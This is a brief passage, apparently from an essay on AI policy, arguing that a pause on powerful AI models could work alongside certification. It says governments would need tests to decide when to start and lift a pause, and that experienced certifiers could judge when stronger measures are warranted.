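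A pause could also work alongside certification. Governments would need tests to decide when to begin a pause, which models to stop, and what evidence would justify lifting it. Amodei thinks stronger measures may become necessary if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. Certifiers who had spent a few years examining these companies would be better able to tell when that had happened.
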